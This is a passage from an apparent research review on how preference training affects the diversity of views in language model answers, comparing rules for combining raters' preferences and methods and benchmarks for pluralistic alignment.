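Some of the variety that training removes is not worth keeping. The base models in Samuel and colleagues' table gave more than eight distinct answers out of ten, but they followed checkable instructions only 9% to 35% of the time. In the original NoveltyBench results, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave the highest number of distinct answers (6.74) of all 20 models, but scored lower than GPT-4o on a measure that combines novelty with quality.

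Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on tasks with checkable answers by measuring variety again among only the correct answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was real narrowing. In mathematics 57–64% remained, and on two programming tests 38% and less than 10% remained. These shares don't apply to contested questions, which have no answer key, but incoherent answers can inflate a base model's variety score there too. For example, a base model asked five times about the voting age might give two answers in favour, one against and two off topic, while the trained model gives three in favour and two against. A count of distinct answers could then fall even though the split between the two sides became more even.

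A single long answer can also contain several views. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers to requests for a metaphor about time. Of these, 132 gave a list instead of one metaphor, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in such lists. Most of the lists came from five of the 15 models. If a model answers the voting-age question five times with the same even-handed summary, its answers count as one distinct answer with zero entropy, but every reader sees the case for each side. This is still narrowing if the base model argued for each side in separate answers, but readers lose much less than if all five answers argued in favour.

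### How reliable are survey-style tests?

Survey questions avoid some of these problems because the options are fixed and human answers exist for comparison. But a model's answers can change with the form of the question. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt formats and option orders, and their main results held.

The language of the prompt can make a bigger difference. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that models leaned less towards secular and self-expression values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and that some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. Barmettler's questionnaire and referendum tests also gave different results.

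Measured variety also depends on how the prompt is worded. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other phrasings of their metaphor prompts, such as asking the model to avoid clichés. With the most effective phrasings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. The number of different ideas did not reliably rise, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled.

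Fixed answer options can also make a model appear to hold a stance it would not take in conversation. Santurkar and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the listed options and handled refusals separately, so a model that would normally set out both sides was still assigned a position on every question. Giving the base model and the trained model identical questions removes some of the effect of wording, but not all of it. A base model has had little or no training in answering questions directly, so a change in its answers after training may partly reflect an improved ability to follow the format.

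## Would another way of combining preferences treat minority views better?

A wider range of candidate answers helps a minority view only if the rule for combining raters' preferences doesn't discard that view. The usual method gives each answer a single score based on all raters' choices, which in its ideal form amounts to the Borda rule. Researchers have proposed other rules and ways to avoid choosing one answer for everyone.

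### Nash learning

In Nash learning from human feedback, developers train a model to predict how often raters prefer one answer to another, instead of giving each answer a score. They use these predicted rates as payoffs in a game where two language models answer the same prompt, and they look for a model that no rival beats on average. Halpern and colleagues explain that training approximates this by having the model compete against versions of itself. With a single prompt and no KL penalty, the result is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, a mix of answers that wins at least as often as it loses against any other mix.

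Suppose answer A argues for votes at sixteen, B argues against, and C sets out both sides. 40% of raters rank them A, B, C because they prefer a clear argument for either side to a balanced answer. Another 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A then beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. If a model always gives the same answer, a rival can beat it by always giving one of the others.

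The unbeaten mix is 50% A, 20% B and 30% C. A rival that always answers A leads by 30 points against B and trails by 20 against C, so its average lead over the mix is 0.2 × 30 − 0.3 × 20 = 0. Rivals that always answer B or C also break even.

This mix keeps all three answers, but not in proportion to their support. B is the first choice of 35% of raters but gets only 20% of the outputs. Each answer's share depends on the margin between the other two, and A gets half because B beats C by the widest margin. The Borda rule, which ranks answers by average win rate, would put B first with 55%, followed by A with 52.5% and C with 42.5%.

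When majority preferences don't form a cycle, the unbeaten model no longer mixes answers. For example, if A and B are the only answers and 51% of raters prefer A, the only unbeaten model always answers A. A model that answered B one time in ten would lose to it by 0.2 percentage points.

A KL penalty softens this. With a penalty weight of 0.01 and a base model that gives both answers equally often, Nash learning gives A 73% of the outputs, compared with 98% under standard training. The results differ because a 51/49 split gives A an advantage of 0.01 in the Nash game but 0.04 on the Bradley-Terry scale. A developer could therefore get the same 73% from standard training by making the penalty four times as heavy.

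The main advantage of Nash learning is its guarantee about average benefit. Gölz and colleagues prove that it keeps distortion at the unavoidable minimum for any base model and any way of sampling the comparisons, so it avoids the exponential losses that RLHF can incur. But a good average does not protect minorities, since the 49% who prefer B in the 51/49 case never get it.

### Raising the worst-off group

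Max-min training directly optimises for the group that does worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first sort raters into groups according to their choices. They take several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. They then refit each reward model to its own raters, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. During training, they repeatedly find the group with the lowest average reward and update the language model to raise that group's reward.

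They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating raters with conflicting tastes. When majority raters outnumbered minority raters by ten to one, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. Across three pairs of groups, the minority preferred answers from language models trained on such data to the original model's answers only 45–46% of the time. Max-min training raised this to 56–60%, while the majority's win rate was at most about one point below the best result from a single reward model.

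The loss may be small because the tastes tested were compatible. In a smaller experiment with film reviews, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and a short positive review satisfies both groups. No single answer can satisfy both groups if one wants the case for votes at sixteen and the other wants the case against. The table shows a hypothetical example in which 90% of users want the case for, 10% want the case against, and each user gets a benefit of 1 from the answer they want and 0 from the other.

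| Rule | Majority's benefit | Minority's benefit | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average, or Nash learning | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Follow a randomly chosen person | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| At least 0.2 for each group | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| Max-min | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Max-min training lowers the average by 0.4 here. If the minority were 1% of users instead of 10%, max-min would still give each side half of the outputs, and the average would fall from 0.99 to 0.50. Group size doesn't affect the split under this rule, so a small faction gains a lot by being recognised as a separate group.

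A developer who sets a minimum benefit for each person or group, as in the third row, can choose how much of the average benefit to give up. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the effect of such minimums for 2,387 raters in the Community Alignment dataset. The average benefit fell further as they raised the minimum, because a small number of people had preferences that could be met only by making outputs much worse for everyone else.

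Following the preference of one randomly chosen person gives each view a chance of being chosen in proportion to its support. People also have no reason to misreport their preferences, since a person's report matters only if that person is drawn. Across four datasets, including choices about kidney allocation and trolley problems, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that this rule lost between 16% and 42% of the best achievable improvement over choosing an option at random. They also prove that the loss can be much larger when a small group has a very strong preference and the majority mildly prefers the opposite. In the Pell Grant example, the random draw would usually pick a well-off student.

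### Discounting near-duplicates

In the earlier paraphrase example, a near-copy helped a view under the Borda rule, but near-copies can also hurt a view. In the three-answer example, B comes first. Suppose the developer adds two rewordings of B that raters like as much as the original. A beats each rewording by 65 to 35, which raises A's average from 52.5% to about 59%. B ties with each, which lowers its average from 55% to 52.5%, so A now comes first.

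Halpern and colleagues describe a correction developed by Procaccia and colleagues. It treats every possible answer as a point in space and weights each candidate by the share of that space that is closer to it than to any other candidate. Near-copies therefore share the weight of one region. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two candidates' weights, and a small penalty discourages extreme scores. A near-copy then gets almost the same score as the original, and adding it hardly changes the scores of the other answers, so B would lead again in the example.

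The correction helps whichever view the sampling hurt, whether or not it is a minority view. A majority view that had gained from its opponents' repetition would lose that advantage. The proof also assumes that raters respond similarly to similar answers. In the earlier example where every rater preferred one wording of B to its paraphrase, giving each wording half of B's weight would still leave the preferred wording ahead of A.

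The result also depends on how the developer measures similarity. A measure based on wording could treat opposite views that use similar words as copies and make them share a weight.

Nash learning needs no correction for exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change its result, however close they are. If A barely beats B, adding a slightly better wording of B that barely beats A can shift all of the outputs to that new wording.

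### Asking each rater for more

Other proposals change what developers ask raters, because developers can't tell indifference from deep division when each rater compares only one pair of answers. Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent between answers A, B and C and picks at random. In another population, half the raters rank the answers A, C, B and the other half rank them B, C, A. Raters in both populations would split 50/50 on every pair.

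Asking each rater for two comparisons clearly distinguishes the divided population from the indifferent one. In the divided population, everyone who prefers A to C also prefers C to B, while only half of the indifferent raters who pick A over C also pick C over B. Asking raters to choose the best of all three answers also distinguishes the populations, because a third of the indifferent raters choose C, the balanced answer, but nobody in the divided population does.

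Halpern and colleagues add that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons can recover the full mix of rater types, and best-of-three questions reveal nearly everything about raters' preferences. The time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

With this information, a developer could pursue goals other than the highest average benefit. One is to maximise Nash welfare, which multiplies people's benefits together and is a different idea from Nash learning. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to every user, and another is worth 3 to half of users and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but multiplying the benefits for one user from each half gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second. The first answer, which benefits everyone equally, therefore has higher Nash welfare.

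Better data help a minority only if the method uses them. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same lower limit on worst-case loss applies to RLHF and Nash learning however many comparisons each user makes. Both methods pool the results, which discards the connection between one person's choices. To keep that connection, the dataset must also record which choices came from the same rater.

### Keeping the disagreement in the reward

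A distributional reward model, such as the one that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. If 70% of raters would score an answer at 1 and 30% at −2, the average is 0.1, close to that of a tolerable answer that everyone scores at 0. The distribution shows the difference. A developer could rank answers by, say, their 20th percentile, which would put the divisive answer well below the tolerable one. This protects a minority from answers it strongly dislikes, but it also penalises the minority's own favourite if most other people dislike it.

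Another approach is to train a small set of reward models. In work summarised in the survey by Halpern and colleagues, some of the same researchers fit the set so that, for every pair of answers, the share of models that score one higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. The method needs neither the raters' identities nor a list of groups. In the three-answer cycle, three reward models weighted 40%, 35% and 25% would reproduce all the splits exactly, which no single score can do.

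If a service then picked one of these reward models at random for each request and returned the model's highest-scoring answer, the outputs would be 40% A, 35% B and 25% C, the same as the raters' first choices. The majority would get its preferred answer less often so that others could sometimes get theirs, as happens when a service follows a random person.

Sometimes more than one set of reward models matches every pair, though. When all pairs split 50/50, two opposed reward models fit perfectly, and so do six, one for each possible ranking. The set of two would never return the balanced answer, while the set of six would return it a third of the time. Choosing between them requires the richer questions described above.

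### Different answers for different groups

All the rules so far give every user the same answer or mix of answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) show in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* how much this can reduce users' average benefit. Suppose two equally large groups want opposite answers, and each user gets a benefit of 1 from the right answer and 0 from the wrong one. If a shared model gives the first answer with probability p, the average benefit is half of p plus half of 1 − p, which is always one half. If the model's answer can depend on the user's group, everyone can get the answer they want, and the average benefit is 1.

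Groups overlap, so training a separate model for each would not settle which answer to give someone who belongs to several, such as a woman over sixty who works from home. The method of Brodkey and colleagues keeps a separate mix of answers for each group and serves each user a weighted blend of the mixes for the groups they belong to. After each comparison, it updates the mix and the weight of every group that includes the rater.

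With enough data, this gives every listed group the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. The standard for each group is the best single mix it could have had for itself. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows the model to give it, the loss almost disappears.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with the coffees standing in for candidate answers. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, trained on those comparisons, and measured the benefit with other people's ratings. The six groups were the whole population and five defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home.

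| Method | Distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Group-conditioned learning | 1.08 |
| The same method without group information | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |
| All four coffees equally often | 1.12 |

A distortion of 1.28 means that the best mix for the worst-served group would have given it 28% more benefit than it got. Nash learning and the version without group information raised the population's average benefit but left several groups worse off than if everyone had received a random coffee.

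A second test, with simulated ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", gave similar results of 1.07 with group information and 1.36 for Nash learning. The advantage persisted when the simulated choices contained random errors. But neither test involved training a language model, and the coffee groups were a favourable test because the researchers chose them after looking at a reserved part of the data and included some whose tastes were known to differ.

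### Voting on a shared statement

Sometimes people need one statement that they can all accept. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes such statements for small groups. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to sixteen.

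Participants, usually in groups of five, each wrote a short opinion in private. A language model drafted many group statements, and a personalised reward model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then held a simulated election among the drafts using the Schulze method, which selects any option that beats all the others head to head and prevents near-identical options from splitting the vote. Participants ranked the leading statements themselves, criticised the winner, and voted again on revised versions.

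Participants preferred the system's statement to a trained human mediator's 56% of the time. Outside raters judged the system's statements better at capturing the majority's perspective, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's. After the discussions, groups were less divided and support for the majority position had grown.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than that. The critiques therefore seem to have helped minorities. The voting rule itself does little to protect them, because a one-sided statement that three of five members rank first beats every rival and wins. Such statements presumably didn't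 win because the drafts were meant to combine opinions and participants in the majority were willing to endorse those drafts.

Because the vote is a separate step, a developer could replace it with a rule that gives minorities more weight. An earlier version of the system was tested with several, including one based only on the preferences of the most dissatisfied participant. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that rules based on strength of preference can reward people who exaggerate.

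*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews later criticism of the system. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas never proposed steering discussion towards consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing the training data, target and voting rule already means taking a view of what deliberation is for. These objections apply even if every participant likes the statement, because a minority can endorse a text that mentions its concerns and still lose the chance to have its case heard in full.

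### Who defines the groups and chooses the rule

Brodkey and colleagues' method requires a list of groups before training begins, and information about which groups each user belongs to. A minority that nobody listed gets no guarantee of its own. If opponents of votes at sixteen are spread evenly across ages, genders and occupations, sorting users by those traits won't identify them. Brodkey and colleagues prove that such uninformative groups can't improve on the worst-case guarantee for a shared model. Chakraborty and colleagues infer groups from raters' choices, but set the number of groups to two in their tests.

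Group-specific answers can also confirm what people already think. In the example with two opposed groups, the average benefit doubles because supporters see only the case for votes at sixteen and opponents see only the case against. By that measure, the result is perfect. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views, and they note that some researchers want to limit it. The service may then still produce a minority view but show it only to people who already hold it.

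Even when raters' full rankings are known, the choice of rule determines which views prevail. The next table applies five rules to the raters in the three-answer cycle, with no KL penalty. For max-min, it treats the three sets of raters as groups and assumes that a first choice is worth 1, a second 0.5 and a last 0.

| Rule | A (for) | B (against) | C (both sides) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda rule | 0% | 100% | 0% |
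| Schulze method | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Set of reward models, one picked at random | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Max-min | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The Borda rule selects B because B's large win over C outweighs its single defeat. The Schulze method selects A because A's only defeat, by 60 to 40, is the narrowest of the three. So raters who want the case for votes at sixteen would have reason to argue for the Schulze method, and those who want the case against would have reason to argue for the Borda rule.

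## Can a model be trained to present or represent several perspectives?

The choice between voting rules matters less if a model doesn't have to settle on one view. It could set out several views in one answer, argue for whichever view a user requests, or give different views on different occasions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines these as three separate aims for pluralistic alignment, the effort to build models that serve people with different values and views.

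### Three aims

Overton pluralism means a single answer gives every reasonable view. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Steerable pluralism means the model faithfully takes on a view when asked to. Distributional pluralism means that, over many repeated answers, the model gives each view as often as a chosen population does. The table applies the three aims to the prompt "Should the voting age be lowered to sixteen?", for a population split 50/50.

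| Aim | What the model does | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives the case for, the case against, and the case for a trial in local elections, all in one answer | Does the answer contain every reasonable view? |
| Steerable | Argues against the change when a user asks for an opponent's view | Would opponents recognise the argument as theirs? |
| Distributional | Argues for the change in half of its answers and against it in the other half | Do the shares match the population's? |

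Each aim needs a group of people to compare the model with. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works available by mid-October 2026, argue that a claim of pluralism means little until it specifies whose judgments define success. Their main example can be applied to a change in the voting age. Suppose 80% of younger people and 20% of older people support the change, and the two groups are the same size. A model that reverses these figures still matches the overall 50/50 split, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points in each group.

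A model can also match a population well overall and still leave out a view. If a population splits 70/20/10 between three answers and a model splits 70/30/0, only a tenth of the model's answers are misplaced, but it never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose.

Wu and Bodhwani propose a test for steering, which means instructing a model to take a group's view. They compare the model's answers with the group's real answers, both with and without the instruction. The instruction succeeds only if it brings the model's answers closer to the group's, since a model can change its answers a lot by moving towards a stereotype. Most of the reward models that Elle prompted with a description of a group failed this test.

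### How close do ordinary models come?

Fine-tuning seems to move models away from the distributional aim. Sorensen and colleagues compared the answers of several language models, before and after fine-tuning, with survey answers from different countries. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, the distance from American answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and every other model they tested also moved further away on these surveys. The models had been through different kinds of fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

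*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* gives a more favourable account of the same change. It re-examines earlier reports that models' open-ended answers become less varied after fine-tuning, and attributes most of the loss of variety to two causes. Fine-tuned models leave out irrelevant and unhelpful content, and they write longer answers that combine what the base model would have spread over several responses.

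The best evidence on how complete answers that present several perspectives are comes from asking people whether they feel represented. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 people who matched the United States population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant wrote short answers to three of 60 contested questions and rated eight models' answers to them from 1 to 5 for how well they represented the participant's own perspective. Participants also voted on statements others had written, and the researchers grouped people who voted alike.

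Each group counts as one view. A model's answer covers a view if that group's average rating is at least 4, and the model's score is the share of views it covers, averaged over the questions. The eight models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, averaged 0.39. Covering exactly one view per question would have scored 0.169, so on average the answers covered more than one view. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the score only to 0.687, which means about a third of the views were missing from every model's answer.

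A second version of the score weights each view by how many people hold it. On a gun control question with six views, an answer that covers the views of 61% and 5% of participants scores 0.33 without weights and 0.66 with them. The models averaged 0.48 on the weighted score. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more within large groups, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. Balanced answers may also miss the threshold, because someone whose view gets one fair paragraph out of five may not feel "mostly represented".

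Results depended on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the 15 political questions but had the lowest weighted score on the other 45, which covered subjects such as religion, work and family.

### Combining several models

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) is the starting point for most later methods. Its researchers took a 7-billion-parameter model and made six versions of it, training each on news or social-media text from the American left, centre or right. These "community models" comment on the user's question, and a larger main model uses their comments in a different way for each aim:

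- For an Overton answer, the main model summarises all six comments.
- For a steerable answer, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested view and writes a response based on it.
- For a distributional answer, it calculates its answer probabilities once for each comment and averages them, with weights such as the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents.

The method needs no retraining of the main model, so it works with commercial models whose internals are closed. In tests on situations with a list of relevant values, it covered on average 68.5% more of those values than the comparison methods did. Telling a model to reflect diverse values brought no reliable gain and often produced stiff "on one hand, on the other" answers. The steering gains were smaller, with ChatGPT's accuracy at predicting a demographic group's most common answer to survey questions rising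 from 53.1% to 56.4%.

On international surveys, the method brought models' answers about 15% closer to those of real respondents. The improvement was largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%), which is expected because the community models were trained mainly on American text. Adding a seventh model trained on descriptions of African cultures brought answers for African countries 6.7% closer. Developers can therefore add a model for a missing group, provided they notice that it is missing.

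The main model also filters the community models' comments and adds to them. Only 51.2% of the comments reached the final answer in some form, and about a third of the answer's sentences came from none of them. The researchers found no significant bias against left, centre or right in what the main models kept. Still, a view can be lost at this stage even if a community model expressed it well.

Later tests were less encouraging. In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) applied Modular Pluralism to a benchmark of health dilemmas, using seven main models. With six of the seven, it covered fewer of the relevant values than the main model did on its own. Its community models had learned from political news and social media, which may have contained little about medical consent or treatment.

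### Steering a model from the inside

Zheng and colleagues replace the community models with one model that they push towards a different value for each comment. They start from a list of 31 values drawn from psychology, cultural research, moral philosophy and AI safety, including tradition, individualism, utilitarianism, karma and honour. For each prompt, a separate model scores how relevant each value is, and they keep the six highest-scoring values.

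The next step uses activations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. For each value, the researchers collect pairs of texts with the same context but opposite stances on the value, and find the direction in which the activations differ. If h is an activation and v is the direction for a value, the steered activation is

h + λv

VISPA brings out a value in a language model by adding a direction to the model's representation. Fein and colleagues used a related method to weaken a bias in a reward model, by removing a direction. VISPA sets the strength of the steering, λ, separately for each prompt, at about the lowest level that makes the value show in the text. Steering towards several conflicting values at once would make the text unstable, so the model writes one comment per value. A main model then combines the comments in the same three ways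 as in Modular Pluralism.

The table shows the average percentage of relevant values that each of four models, out of the seven main ones, covered in its answers to the health dilemmas. The role-play method, Ethos, prompts a single model to answer as several people.

| Main model | On its own | Modular Pluralism | Role-play prompts | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 14.8 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
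| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 | 25.1 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 34.9 |

VISPA came first with five of the seven main models, and role-play prompts came first with the other two, both Qwen models. On the general benchmarks from the Modular Pluralism paper, tested with Llama 2 13B, VISPA was barely ahead of role-play on coverage (30.3% against 30.0%) but clearly better at matching how real populations split (a distance of 0.25 against 0.38, where lower is better). Two volunteers judged 100 pairs of answers and preferred VISPA to role-play in 55, with 30 ties.

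Choosing relevant values raised coverage by at most five points compared with picking six values at random, and with one model the random values gave slightly higher coverage. Choosing relevant values helped more with matching populations, where it cut the distance for Llama 2 7B from 0.28 to 0.18.

One of the researchers' examples suggests why coverage stays well below half. For a prompt about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer, the benchmark lists four relevant values: protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law. VISPA chose benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. None of the 31 values on its list corresponds closely to property or the environment, so those two concerns appear only if a comment on another value raises them.

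### Rewarding coverage of views

The methods above run several steps for each answer. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, instead train a single small model to list several perspectives and then summarise them. They use GRPO with a KL penalty, much as developers do in ordinary preference training, but the score no longer predicts which answer people would prefer. It has three parts:

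- up to 1.5 points for the share of reference perspectives that the answer matches
- up to 0.3 points for the share of its perspectives that are distinct from one another
- up to 0.2 points for following the required format

This changes the effect of concentrating on high-scoring answers. An argument for votes at sixteen and an argument against each match one reference perspective, so training favours neither over the other, but it favours an answer containing both over either alone. If training makes the model give nearly the same answer every time, that answer at least covers several perspectives.

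The researchers trained a model to measure how similar two sentences are in meaning, and used it to match the perspectives in an answer one to one with the reference perspectives. Without the one-to-one rule, superficial overlaps in wording earned credit, and the trained model's coverage fell from 54.6 to 39.4 on prompts with five reference perspectives. When the researchers removed the small reward for distinctness, the model padded its answers with more and more text to pick up extra matches.

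On the researchers' own test prompts, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 27.3 for coverage when asked for several perspectives. After training, it scored 47.2 without being asked. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when asked. But on the questions used by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the trained Qwen3, at 0.441 against 0.428. Qwen3 scored 0.337 on those questions without the training, so the training helped there too.

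The results of the two tests may differ because the training prompts and the researchers' test prompts come from the same dataset. A language model wrote the dataset's reference perspectives, and people reviewed them. A model trained on these perspectives learns which ones the dataset tends to list, and this could explain part of its lead on the first test. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may lean towards the values of majority groups.

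### When another model judges the coverage

Most of these coverage figures come from a model, because asking people is slow and expensive. *Modular Pluralism* and VISPA both use a classifier to detect whether a sentence in the answer implies a given value. Fu and colleagues also use their similarity model as the reward model, so its mistakes affect what the language model learns. Suppose it recognises arguments for votes at sixteen in any wording, but recognises arguments against only in stock phrases. Training would then produce varied, natural arguments for and clichés against, and a test with the same similarity model would show full coverage of both sides.

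Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared a model judge with human raters. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written opinion and some of the participant's ratings of other answers, and had it predict the remaining ratings. Its ranking of the models correlated at 0.88 with the human ranking. They suggest using the judge to narrow down a list of candidate models before a study with people, and it is accurate enough for that. The correlation does not show that the judge is equally accurate for every view, and the judges in *PoliticsBench* may have leaned the same way.

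Coverage also depends on what information about the user is in the prompt. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* introduces PluralEval, a test that compares models' answers with what people wrote in real online discussions. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), PluralEval extracts individual opinions from the discussions, groups similar ones, and uses a model to judge which groups an answer expresses. Answers covered fewer opinions when the prompt included the user's own belief. A user who starts with "I think sixteen-year-olds should vote" may therefore see fewer opposing arguments than one who only asks whether they should.

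Models mention the topics people raise more easily than they represent how people combine them. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares generated book reviews with human ones. When Gemini 2.5 wrote reviews in the voices of many different personas, it mentioned 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised. Every model tested covered a considerably smaller share of whole perspectives, meaning the combinations of topics found in individual reviews.

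### Even-handedness

Developers often describe their goal as fairness between political sides. Meta, for example, aims for Llama 4 to present both sides of an issue. That is a narrower standard than Overton pluralism, because an issue can have more than two views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six on gun control.

A common test of even-handedness is to compare a model's answers to matching requests from opposite sides, as the judges in *Clash of Languages* did. A model that writes equally good essays for and against letting sixteen-year-olds vote treats the two sides alike, even if neither essay mentions the other side's case. A model that refuses both requests also treats them alike, which is a reason to score refusals separately. This test measures something closer to steerable pluralism than to Overton pluralism, because each user gets the side they asked for.

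Models that cover more views may even look less neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study in which people judged the political slant of models' answers. Across the seven models and 15 questions that the two studies shared, models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). Seven models are too few to establish a general rule, but one plausible explanation is that a vague centrist answer offends nobody and leaves out most of what people think. Llama 4 Maverick, the model built to Meta's standard, had a middling coverage score.

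### Who decides which views are reasonable?

A model can't present every view anyone ever held, so Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". They don't specify how large a swath has to be, and a minimum of 10% would exclude the gun-control view that 5% of participants held. A developer can also add further limits, for example for safety.

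Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, warn that such limits may silence marginalised people whose views fall outside the mainstream. They add that some communities, particularly indigenous groups, do not want AI developers to collect their opinions, so a missing view is not always an oversight. Defenders of such limits can reply that training a model on ordinary preferences also excludes some views, but nobody can see which ones. A written list of views gives excluded people something specific to object to. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that datasets record who proposed each view, who judged it reasonable and who disagreed. Of the papers they could classify by both aim and reference population, none tested whether an answer covers the views that a particular country or social group considers reasonable.

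### Does listing views give weak ones too much weight?

An answer that gives two views a paragraph each can suggest that they are equally well supported. Journalists call this false balance. Sorensen and colleagues partly avoid the problem by separating reasonable answers from correct ones. A question with conclusive evidence, such as whether vaccines cause autism, has one correct answer, so a model has no range of views to present.

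For the harder cases in between, they suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, though they note that language models are not good at this. "Most economists expect small job losses, and a minority expect large ones" would be more informative than two paragraphs of equal length, but only if the proportions were right.

Current scores give models little reason to include such information. The reward that Fu and colleagues use counts every reference perspective equally, so a weak argument earns as much as a strong one. Weighting perspectives by popularity reduces the incentive to include weak arguments, but it treats popularity as evidence and reduces the penalty for omitting minority views. In the gun-control example, omitting the view that 5% of people hold lowers the unweighted score by 0.17 points and the weighted score by 0.05.

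### Should a model copy a population's mistakes?

A model that matches a population's views also repeats its errors, such as a misconception that half of all people believe. Sorensen and colleagues suggest removing unreasonable answers first, then matching how common each remaining answer is in the population. This again raises the question of who decides what is reasonable.

Faithful steering has the same problem. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) tested whether language models would follow an organisation's past practice. They estimated how much weight the organisation's earlier decisions had given to each fact about a case, told the models these weights, and measured how similar the models' own weights were to the organisation's on a scale from −1 to 1. On fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights, telling one model the court's weights raised its similarity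 from −0.21 to about 0.70.

On German consumer credit decisions, no model scored above 0.21. The past decisions had given an applicant's sex and marital status about as much weight as time in a job, and had also counted whether the applicant was a foreign worker. The models did not readily adopt those weights. This is a failure by the standard of steerable pluralism, but a model that succeeded might have reproduced illegal discrimination.

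### Can one model meet all three aims?

Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may not be able to include the full range of reasonable views in each answer (Overton), give each view as often as a population holds it (distributional), and argue one side on request (steerable). A view that 5% of people hold appears in every Overton answer but in only one distributional answer out of twenty. If a model gives everyone the same balanced summary, it can't also match a population in which most people take a side. A model that argues one side on request leaves out views that an Overton answer must contain. Ziems and colleagues worry that such steering will create personal echo chambers.

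When the task is clear, it can determine how a model should handle different perspectives. Someone seeking advice on a contested decision needs to see the range of views, a student preparing for a debate needs one side argued well, and a researcher piloting a survey needs views in realistic proportions. Sorensen and colleagues note that random variation between answers may be undesirable in customer support. But a user who only types "Should the voting age be lowered to sixteen?" has not said which kind of answer they want, so the developer's default determines what they get.
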